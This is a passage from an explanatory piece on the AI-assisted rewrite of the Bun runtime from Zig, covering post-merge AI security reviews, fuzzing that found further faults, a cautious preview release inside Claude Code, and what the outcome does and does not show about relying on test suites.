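After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. A hundred billion fuzzing runs led to about 15 more pull requests to fix faults in code that had already passed the entire test suite. Some of those faults may also have been in the Zig version.

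Sumner was confident enough to merge the port once the tests passed, but not to release it to everyone. The team offered it as a preview, and Anthropic began using it in Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the unreleased version number in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed any change except a slightly faster start. That is good evidence that the new version handled what Claude Code needs, but Claude Code may not use the parts of Bun that still have defects.

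Nineteen known regressions in about a million new lines is a very good result for a rewrite of this size. But AI reviewers, a person who knew the program, and a cautious release all contributed, so the result is not evidence about tests alone. A new feature would also be harder to delegate than the rewrite was, because none of Bun's existing tests would cover it.
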